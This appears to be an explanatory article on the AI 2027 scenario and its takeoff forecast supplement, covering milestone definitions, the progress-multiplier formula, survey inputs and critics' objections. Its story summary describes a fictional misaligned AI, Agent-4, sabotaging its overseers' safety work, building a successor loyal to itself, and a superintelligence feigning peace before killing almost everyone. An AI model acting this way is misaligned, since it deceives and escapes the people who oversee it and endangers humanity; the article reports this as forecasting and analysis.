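# The year-long takeoff forecast in AI 2027 and who would get to decide

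## What are AI 2027 and its takeoff supplement?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop from mid-2025 into the 2030s. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and by December 2027 or April 2028, depending on the ending, they far surpass people at every kind of intellectual work. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published the scenario on 3 April 2025 as its first major release, with a set of research supplements. One of these, *Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), covers the fastest part of the scenario, the "takeoff" from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and in many copies. Superintelligence is an AI vastly better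 than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for the length of takeoff is about one year.

### Authors, method and status

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI and had published an earlier AI scenario in 2021. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, recalled in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 and later concentrated on the supplements about timing. Thomas Larsen, who founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

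The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises (group simulations of how advanced AI might arrive) and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives looser counts of more than a dozen exercises behind the scenario and over 30 run in all. A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The organisers start there because they consider it the last moment in the story that is close to a robust prediction. After that point, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

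Kokotajlo and colleagues offer the scenario as a prediction, "not a recommendation or exhortation". They do not endorse many of the choices their characters make in either ending, though they do think slowing down is better than racing. Lifland explained in the AXRP interview that the team wrote down what they thought most likely on large matters, such as government involvement, but had to fill out the story with details they thought individually improbable, such as the exact goals of the AIs. The broad pattern of who decides is therefore part of the forecast, while a particular contract or committee is closer to illustration.

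### The story

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its competitors by three to nine months. It builds AIs that are especially good at AI research to speed up its own work. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI. Agent-2 can triple the pace by January 2027. China steals Agent-2 the next month and gives it to DeepCent, the fictional company at the centre of a nationalised Chinese effort. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and by June most of the company's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. DeepCent is two months behind in August. Agent-4, introduced in the September chapter, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it speed up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold.

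Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning it has not adopted the goals its makers tried to give it. OpenBrain's safety researchers find inconclusive signs that it is sabotaging their work. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, the government increases its control over the company, and a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

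The story has two endings from this point. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and politicians and generals come to rely on it for nearly everything. The superintelligence makes a sham peace with its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI they jointly designed kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from an older model, in a form whose reasoning people can read. The President uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain most of the trailing American companies' computing power. An aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and humanity survives, with a very small group of people in control of the AIs.

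Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible course of events. They then added the slowdown ending to show what it might take for humans to stay in control, though even there the company gains only a few months. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in a two- or three-month pause, but could not come up with one that seemed realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to make.

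### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland mark the takeoff with four milestones, of which the superhuman coder (SC) has the most concrete definition. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must on average finish AI research coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. Speed is measured by time to completion, not by how fast the AI "thinks", and one agent may consist of several copies of a model working together. The number of human researchers is the staff the company would have had on 2025 trends without any automation, so layoffs do not change the threshold. The definition does not cover deciding which experiments are worth running. In the story, Agent-3 runs as 200,000 copies, which together are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed.

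A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same requirements of speed and number for all of AI research. Beyond coding, this mainly requires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

The two higher milestones are defined by the spread of ability among humans. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median, on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, an SIAR's work must be worth sixteen times the best researcher's. The requirements of 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers still apply. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must meet a similar standard on every cognitive task, measured against the best and median professionals in a whole field rather than a single company.

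The SC definition is easier to check than the SIAR and ASI definitions, because a company could count agents and time tasks. The SIAR and ASI thresholds depend on a scale of human ability, and for AI researchers Kokotajlo and Lifland had little evidence about that scale beyond a survey of eight acquaintances who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Software and hardware

AI improves in two ways. Developers can use more computing power, or "compute", which requires more or better chips. They can also improve the software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn a given amount of compute into a capable model. In the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for about half of current progress.

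Once AIs do the research, both kinds of improvement could speed up further improvement, since better AIs would design better chips as well as better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because they expect this feedback loop to be stronger there. A company can apply a better training method almost immediately, on chips it already owns, and the improved model can then start looking for the next method. A better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. They therefore ask whether AI could trigger a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which capabilities improve vastly within months or years, mainly because developers use the same compute more efficiently.

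Software progress has its own limits. The scenario's appendix on the subject gives an example in which human researchers halve the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, every year. If AI then made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it levelled off. Faster research would reach the limit sooner without changing it. Getting from AI coders to superintelligence through software alone therefore requires a lot of room for improvement on existing chips, which Kokotajlo and Lifland believe exists.

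### The headline forecast

The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder (SC) exists in March 2027, as in the story, and that training compute does not grow afterwards. On those assumptions, Kokotajlo and Lifland give the following dates. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the date falls before it and a 10% chance that the date falls after it.

| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Date in the race ending |
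|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | none | March 2027 |
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to beyond 2100 | December 2027 |

The median takeoff, from SC to ASI, takes thirteen months. In the race ending it takes nine months, while the slowdown ending reaches ASI in the same month as the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland also write in the supplement that the takeoff will "most likely" take less than a year. This is slightly stronger than their table supports, because a median of thirteen months means the chance of finishing within twelve is a little under one half.

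"About a year" is best read as the middle of a very wide spread. The interval is extremely lopsided, with ASI following the SC by three months at the early end and by more than seventy years at the late end. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that the slow tail of the last step, from SIAR to ASI, is too long, but they find it at least conceivable that software progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow dramatically before reaching ASI. AI 2027 itself gives a rougher and narrower range, in which the climb it describes over 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

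Holding compute fixed makes the estimated takeoff longer, since real companies would keep adding chips, as OpenBrain does. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this omission among the limitations of their model and expect that some growth in hardware would make a fast takeoff more likely, though other considerations point to a slower one. They also asked professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch about the first two steps. The forecasters' median date for the SAR was October 2027, three months later than Kokotajlo and Lifland's, and they put the step from SAR to SIAR at a year instead of about four months. Only three or four people took part, so this is weak evidence, but it is the only outside estimate in the supplement. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

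The story's dates did not come from the model. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their estimates after they had fixed the sequence of events, and they found the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. Lifland told AXRP that making the fictional takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast had some influence on the spacing of the milestones, but it mostly served to explain the authors' reasoning.

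### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

Because of its title, many readers have treated *AI 2027* as a claim about a date. A different supplement, *Timelines Forecast* by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), estimates when takeoff will begin, which is when the leading company first has an SC. All things considered, Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033. Every model in that supplement had 2027 among the most likely single years, which is why people who mostly expected the SC later could set their scenario in 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's front page to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

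The takeoff supplement assumes that a superhuman coder (SC) appears in 2027 and forecasts only what follows. If none appears that year, that alone would not show whether a takeoff would last one year or ten.

The two questions are still connected. AI 2027 notes in a footnote that a later SC would also lengthen its takeoff forecast. Lifland explained to AXRP that much of the uncertainty in both cases is about how much capability a given amount of computing power and research effort will produce. An early SC would suggest that relatively little of either is needed, so the remaining steps to superintelligence would probably take relatively little too, while a late SC would suggest that each further step is likely to take more. Someone who expects the first SC in 2032 therefore cannot simply add thirteen months to get a date for superintelligence. By the time of the interview, Lifland's median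 for a similar stretch, starting from a somewhat weaker kind of automated coder, had grown to two years.

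## How does the supplement get from superhuman coders to superintelligence in about a year?

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the takeoff into three gaps between milestones: superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help, and how many times faster the work would go with the AIs that exist at that point. Dividing the human time by the speedup gives the calendar time. Their median estimates of the human time add up to 118 years, which the speedups reduce to about one year.

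In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explains informally that AI gives research many small boosts that compound.

### Dividing human time by a multiplier

To estimate the human-only time from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that OpenBrain has just built an SC but may not use it for research. The number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed, and no training run may use more computation than the one that produced the SC. The human-only time is the number of years the staff would then need to build an SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the later gaps the same way, imagining an SAR or an SIAR that nobody may use.

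The speedup, called the progress multiplier, is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would have made in five weeks with no AI newer than 2024, its multiplier is 5. Lifland explained to Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, why it makes sense to divide the human-only time by the multiplier. The multiplier compares people and AIs at the same stage of research, with the same easy discoveries left to make, so only the human-only time has to account for ideas getting harder to find.

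The multiplier also grows during each gap, because the AIs keep improving. Kokotajlo and Lifland give it a value of 5 at the SC, 25 at the SAR, 250 at the SIAR and 2,000 at ASI. Between two milestones they let it rise exponentially, so that each equal portion of the work raises it by the same percentage. They ran this as a simulation with thousands of possible human-only times, but for any single set of inputs it comes down to a short formula:

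calendar time = T(1 − a/b) / (a ln(b/a))

Here T is the human-only time, a is the multiplier at the start of the gap, b is the multiplier at the end, and ln is the natural logarithm. After a fraction x of the gap, the multiplier is a(b/a)^x, so a small piece of work that would take people T·dx years takes T·dx / (a(b/a)^x) years with AI. Adding up these pieces from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the expression above.

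For the gap from SC to SAR, T is 4 years, a is 5 and b is 25. The formula gives 4 × 0.8 / (5 × 1.61), which is 0.40 years, or just under five months. If the multiplier had stayed at 5, the gap would have taken 0.8 years. The other two gaps are calculated the same way.

| Gap | Median human-only time | 80% interval | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
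| SC to SAR | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |
| Total | 118 years | | | about 10 months |

Each gap would take humans working alone about five times as long as the one before it, but it takes less calendar time because the multiplier grows faster than the amount of work. Dividing the human-only times by the calendar times gives an average speedup of about 10 from SC to SAR, 64 from SAR to SIAR and nearly 600 from SIAR to ASI.

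These results differ slightly from the published ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland report 0.3 years for the gap from SC to SAR because they also allow a 15% chance that it takes no time, which lowers the median to about 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 calendar years. The 90th percentiles for this gap nearly match, at 0.95 years in their simulation and 0.96 from the formula.

The difference is larger for the total, which is about 10 months by the formula but has a median of 13 months in the simulation. This is because the medians of skewed distributions can't simply be added. A gap can be at most a few months shorter than its median, but it can be years longer, so a slow gap usually adds more time than a fast one saves. The effect is clearest in the last step, from SIAR to ASI. Its median length is two months, but the median date for ASI is five months after the median date for the SIAR.

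### Where the human-only times come from

**SC to SAR.** Kokotajlo and Lifland base their 4-year estimate on what an SC might still lack. They think there is a 15% chance that it lacks nothing important and is already an SAR, or very close to one. People are poor at predicting which skills will be hard for machines, and a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in what they know.

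Kokotajlo and Lifland put 55% on training not having taught the SC some of a researcher's skills. The company would then have to build new training environments, in which AIs might manage a team of SCs, reproduce a paper or predict an experiment's result. If these environments need no more compute than the old ones (25%), Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that human engineers would take about 2 years to design, build and test them. If the environments need much more compute (30%), for example because the AIs have to practise on large projects that last for years of their own working time, the company would have to wait until better algorithms let it run the training on its existing chips. The two forecasters guess that this would take about 5 years.

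The remaining 30% covers the possibility of a scientific obstacle. A researcher may have to learn from much less data than an engineer does, and the methods that produced the SC may need too much data. Research is also harder to grade than code, which can be checked with tests. Kokotajlo and Lifland again guess that overcoming the obstacle would take about 5 years, with a range of 2 to 15, because AI researchers have overcome similar barriers in years rather than decades. They add that the forecast assumes an SC in 2027, and most obstacles that would block an SAR at that date would probably have blocked the SC too.

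They then replace all the cases except the 15% with one lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of high values and a median of 4 years. The case analysis makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the durations are still guesses. Lifland told Filan that the human-only times were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the numbers, and Lifland roughly extrapolated those to the later milestones.

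**SAR to SIAR.** The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns, similar to one in a 2023 report on takeoff speeds by the researcher Tom Davidson. Each time the total research effort ever spent on the problem doubles, the value of AI labour doubles r times, where r, the returns to research effort, is constant. When AIs do the research on a fixed supply of chips, each improvement comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows down if r is below 1.

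Kokotajlo and Lifland measure effort in years of research at 2025 levels. They estimate that OpenBrain will have done about 10 such years of research when an AI can first replace its median researcher, and that people alone would need another 5 to reach an SAR. This is slightly longer than the 4 years from SC to SAR because they expect AI to match the median researcher shortly before the SC arrives. Total effort therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5.

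By definition, the step from SAR to SIAR is twice as long as the step from median researcher to SAR. Under the rule, it takes twice as many doublings of effort, so the factor of 1.5 applies twice. Total effort must reach 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years. Subtracting the 15 years already spent leaves 18.75, which the supplement rounds to 19.

This calculation does not use the value of r, and any constant r would give 19 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland work out afterwards which r their guess implies. Going from 10 years of effort to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling. They take the improvement from median researcher to SAR to be a factor of about 5, or 2.3 doublings, and dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an account of the model that replaced this one, describes r as "crudely estimated" from the human-only time. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and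 later 1.2, and the size of r remains one of the main disputes about takeoff.

The rule also magnifies differences in the starting guess. If people needed 10 years instead of 5 to get from the median researcher to the SAR, r would be 2.3 and the step from SAR to SIAR would take 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the starting guess runs from 1 year to 25. Those endpoints give about 2 years and almost 400 for the step from SAR to SIAR, so the starting guess accounts for nearly all of the table's interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

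Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the last gap, from SIAR to ASI, in units of the distance from SAR to SIAR. They think meeting the ASI standard in AI research takes a little less than one unit, because the median professional in the field is less skilled than the median researcher at a leading company, and that extending the same superiority to every other cognitive task takes about half a unit more. They raise the total from 1.25 to 1.5 to allow for changing returns, with a range of 0.3 to 7.5. Putting the medians into the rule gives 33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75, or about 80 years, and the simulation gives a median of 95.

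The half unit is a large claim because it means an AI vastly better than people at AI research is already most of the way to being vastly better at everything else. In the comments on a critical post on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a reader objected that the supplement gives almost no argument for this claim. One of the forecast's authors agreed and said the team had not got around to writing one. The author's reasons for the claim were that the skills needed for long and varied research projects should carry over to other work, and that an AI that learns from very little data could pick up a new field quickly.

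The claim has only a modest effect on the total. If the gap were 3 units instead of 1.5, people alone would need about 350 years to close it, but with the same multipliers the work would still take only seven months. At speedups of 250 times or more, even centuries of human work take little time, so the multipliers need the closest scrutiny.

### Where the multipliers come from

Given the superhuman coder's speed and numbers, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding as a whole would go about 100 times faster, but research only 5 times faster, because people would still choose the experiments, wait for them to run and discuss the results.

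But automated coding would help indirectly by letting the company get more out of its chips. Companies now divide their chips among many teams, because a team that had all of them would leave them idle while it wrote code. With SCs, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one finished, so the company could put all its chips on the most valuable project. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this would help by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They multiply that by 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments where possible, another 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early, and 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They then reduce the result by up to 20%, because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. This gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. They settle on 5 and call it "just a guess".

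Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the **25x multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher** in three ways. They began by extending the list of factors to an AI that can also choose the experiments. More thinking about what to try contributed a factor of 2 to 8, and better thinking contributed 1.5 to 5. Multiplying these by several smaller factors and the superhuman coder's 5x gave 417. This felt too high to them, so they set it aside.

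Another estimate builds the multiplier up from surveys. It starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast but whose chips run no faster. Each researcher then has one-thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own work, and the estimate depends on how much that slows them down. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast.

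Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the poll's 60% to 40% because they expect researchers at the leading companies to depend more on compute than the people polled do. They then estimated that a thirtyfold cut would leave 22% of the speed, and 30 times 22% is about 7. (Their calculation comes to 26%, which would give nearly 8, but the difference is too small to matter.) Lowering the poll's answer matters more, since 60% would have given about 14. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 because AIs do not need to sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7.

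They then made the imaginary company more like one with SARs:

- Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3. The extra workers could check each experiment more carefully, watch it as it runs and pursue theoretical work that needs little compute.
- Making everyone as good as the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5. This comes from the survey of eight acquaintances, whose median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by its median people. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. A real company already has a mixture of both, so they used the square root of 6.25.
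- Lack of diversity among the copies cuts the total roughly in half, which they describe as a wild guess.

The product is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

The last estimate uses Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of every employee each worked 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. The most cautious researcher thought three years of progress would then take two years, and the most optimistic thought 60 years of progress would take three. Another expected three years of progress in less than four months but thought ten years of progress would take three or four years, so the speedup would fade from ten times to about three.

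Kokotajlo and Lifland took the average answer as about 5. They doubled it because the question was about all AI progress, and only about half of that comes from software. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for having only the best researchers, which gives 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112. They chose 25 as their forecast because they trusted the two survey-based estimates more than the list of factors and were surprised at how closely these agreed.

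The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both estimates include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, and without it both would be about 10. The samples are also small and probably lean towards people who expect fast progress. Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress.

There is good reason to distrust the 417, though. When the five interviewees estimated the separate benefits of fewer bugs, better experiments and so on, the products averaged about 14, nearly three times their direct answers. People seem to overestimate the total when they build it up from parts. Kokotajlo and Lifland built their 5x for the SC the same way, so it may also be too high. If it were 2x, getting from SC to SAR would take about nine months instead of five.

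The survey of eight also asked how much of the difference between the best and median researchers came from research taste, and the median answer was a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this figure for AIs beyond the SAR, because faster coding would no longer help much by then. The SIAR is two such steps above the SAR, and 3.25² is about 10, so they multiply the SAR's 25x by 10 to get 250x for the SIAR.

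The supplement places ASI a further 1.25 units up. On its own, this step would raise the multiplier by a factor of about 18. The supplement reduces that factor to 8 because it expects returns to fall, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

### Which assumption matters most

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not publish a test of how much each multiplier contributes to the result, but it is easy to do one with the formula. The figures below come from a separate calculation. Each row makes the change in the left column and keeps every other input at its median, so the baseline for comparison is the formula's 10 months, not the simulated 13.

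| Change | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 months |
| The multiplier stops rising at 250x | 13 months |
| The multiplier stops rising at 25x | 5 years |
| The multiplier stays at 5x | 24 years |
| Every multiplier is half as large | 1.7 years |
| The SAR's multiplier is 417x, and the later ones rise in proportion | 2.5 months |

The 2,000x multiplier for ASI has little effect on the length of the takeoff, since capping the multiplier at 250x adds less than three months. Capping it at 25x, however, stretches the takeoff to five years. Doubling all the human-only times, which has the same effect as halving the multipliers, still gives a takeoff of less than two years.

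The one-year result therefore depends most on the rise from 25x to 250x. At 25x, AIs already do all the research, matching the quality of the best human researchers and working much faster. To reach 250x on the same chips, they must get about ten times as much progress from each unit of compute by becoming much better than those researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments.

The 3.25 figure behind this describes differences between people. Using it for an SIAR assumes that improvements in taste help as much far above the human range as they do within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland give several reasons to think so. Among the researchers they know of, the benefits of better taste do not seem to level off near the top. They also see no reason why humans should be close to the limits of intelligence, and they speculate that a population a thousand or a million times larger would include someone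 with about ten times the taste of today's best researchers. They think AIs at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments, though they call their reasoning about the ceiling highly speculative.

One researcher Forethought interviewed took the opposite view, arguing that many people are already very good at choosing experiments and that noise in the data limits how much better anyone could get. Neither side has direct evidence, because no AI with research taste far beyond that of the best humans has ever worked on the problem.

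The forecasters have since become less optimistic about this part of the argument. In the supplement's model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. AI Futures Project's newer model uses how quickly AIs have passed through the human range at other tasks to estimate how fast research taste would improve. With its median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. Its median takeoff is therefore slower than the supplement's, even though it adds growth in compute. It still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the supplement's median.

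The human-only times matter more for the slow end of the forecast. At the supplement's multipliers, the upper estimate of 380 human-only years from SAR to SIAR would take about six years, and a million years from SIAR to ASI would take about 1,700. This is why the supplement's interval for ASI extends beyond 2100. Some critics also dispute these times. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, its author agreed that the disagreement was mostly about them, but had not examined the multipliers closely.

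### Admitted limits and outside forecasts

The simulation varies the human-only times but treats the multipliers as certain, so the published range for the length of takeoff includes no uncertainty about the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as a limitation and say they lacked the time to fix it. The omission matters because their own surveys left the SAR's multiplier very uncertain. The 90% interval from the survey-based build-up runs from 8 to 139. If the later multipliers changed in proportion, the formula would give a takeoff of about two years at the low end of that interval and about four months at the high end.

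The supplement leaves out both growth in compute and the time needed to train a new model with each improvement. Including the training time would make takeoff slower. The forecasters added it to their newer model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and this lowered the model's estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

The forecast relies on judgement at nearly every step, from the probabilities of the SC-to-SAR cases to the decision to discard 417. Kokotajlo chose some of the parameters and Lifland chose others, and they did not have time to estimate each one independently. They say the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, though both find it plausible.

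FutureSearch's slower forecasts are a partial check on the supplement's. Their median for the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher was 0.55 years, against Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. The forecasters expected the next gap, to a superintelligent AI researcher, to take another year. Together the two gaps come to about a year and a half, compared with about seven months in the supplement.

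Their human-only time for the gap from SAR to SIAR was shorter than Kokotajlo and Lifland's, at 11.5 years instead of 19. Yet they expected the AI-assisted work to take longer, which implies a much smaller speedup from AI. Dividing the human-only median by the AI-assisted median gives an average speedup of about 12, compared with 64 in the supplement. The comparison is rough because there were only three forecasters, but like the sensitivity test, it points to the multipliers above 25x as the source of the disagreement. They gave no forecast for the gap from SIAR to ASI, where the supplement's multipliers are highest.

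## What are the strongest objections to so fast a takeoff?

Most critics of the takeoff forecast accept that AI will speed up AI research. They doubt that it could make research hundreds of times faster on a fixed supply of chips, because they expect research to hit a limit first, such as tasks that AIs do badly, a shortage of chips for testing ideas, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

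### Tasks that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If a tenth of the work takes as long as before, the whole process can go at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. The blogger Steve Newman applied the rule to the supplement in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. In the comments, he gave an example with 200 research activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. In it, AIs become vastly better than people at 150 of the activities and moderately better at 40, but no better at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. The supplement gives higher multipliers, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for superintelligence (ASI).

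Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this argument, based on Amdahl's law. If coding and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up at all, the law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two. They answered that AI could also choose better experiments. If each experiment were ten times as informative, the same amount of slow work would produce ten times the progress. Newman replied that research does not divide so neatly into choosing experiments and carrying them out. For example, if nobody can reliably judge a model's answers on subjective tasks, choosing better experiments in other areas will not make the model improve quickly at those tasks.

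Another commenter replied by pointing to the milestone definitions. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must do the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast. That includes activities where it is no better than a person, so no part of the thinking still happens at human speed. After that point, only something outside the AI, such as waiting for an experiment to run, can limit the pace of research.

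Newman largely accepted this and, in the follow-up post *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, acknowledged having misunderstood parts of the model, especially the meaning of "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR). But a broader definition makes the SAR harder to build. Newman suspected that producing better models involves many activities far from computer science, and thought the supplement's range of 1.5 to 10 human-only years was too short for building an AI that could do all of them. Newman still found the highest speedups hard to accept, but allowed that this might be a failure of intuition.

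The objection therefore still applies to the estimated distance between the first two milestones. If people needed 20 years instead of 4 to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the supplement's formula would give two years for that step instead of five months. Its rule for the later gaps would lengthen those too.

In a later essay, Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman objects that some faults appear only when people use a product in the real world. For example, the self-driving car company Waymo rented a parking lot next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco, and its idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night, which its developers had evidently not foreseen. AI 2027 leaves almost no time to learn such lessons. Its AIs would have to become superhuman at biology with little help from biologists, and at business strategy with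 little chance to run a business.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from letting models try a problem and quickly checking the result. AI research can probably advance the same way, but biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback.

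This is a serious objection to the last step of the takeoff, from SIAR to ASI, which takes only two months by the supplement's formula. It is weaker against the earlier steps, because a company can test an AI researcher in-house. AI research could accelerate as fast as the supplement predicts while superintelligence in every field took considerably longer.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. The takeoff forecast holds the supply of chips fixed while AI labour grows enormously. How useful that labour is depends on how well it can substitute for more chips.

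Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input caps output. The table shows research output for a lab that starts with equal amounts of labour and experiment compute, weighted equally, and then gets more labour but no more compute.

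| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the lab can at most double its output, no matter how many AI researchers it adds. A smaller weight on compute would raise that limit, but reaching the supplement's 25x would require a weight of 4% or less.

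Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method uses the fact that computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. If it can't, the ratio should have changed little. In symbols, they fitted the equation

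ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. They also allowed for permanent differences between the companies. The estimate was 2.58, which means that a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this evidence, labour and compute are good substitutes.

But perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models more than they need raw compute. In their alternative version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, by dividing its research compute by the compute it used for training. The estimated elasticity then fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

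The two versions reach different results because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment. Computation became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is treated as getting cheaper, that growing share suggests it is replacing labour, but if it is treated as getting more expensive, the same share suggests that companies cannot do without it.

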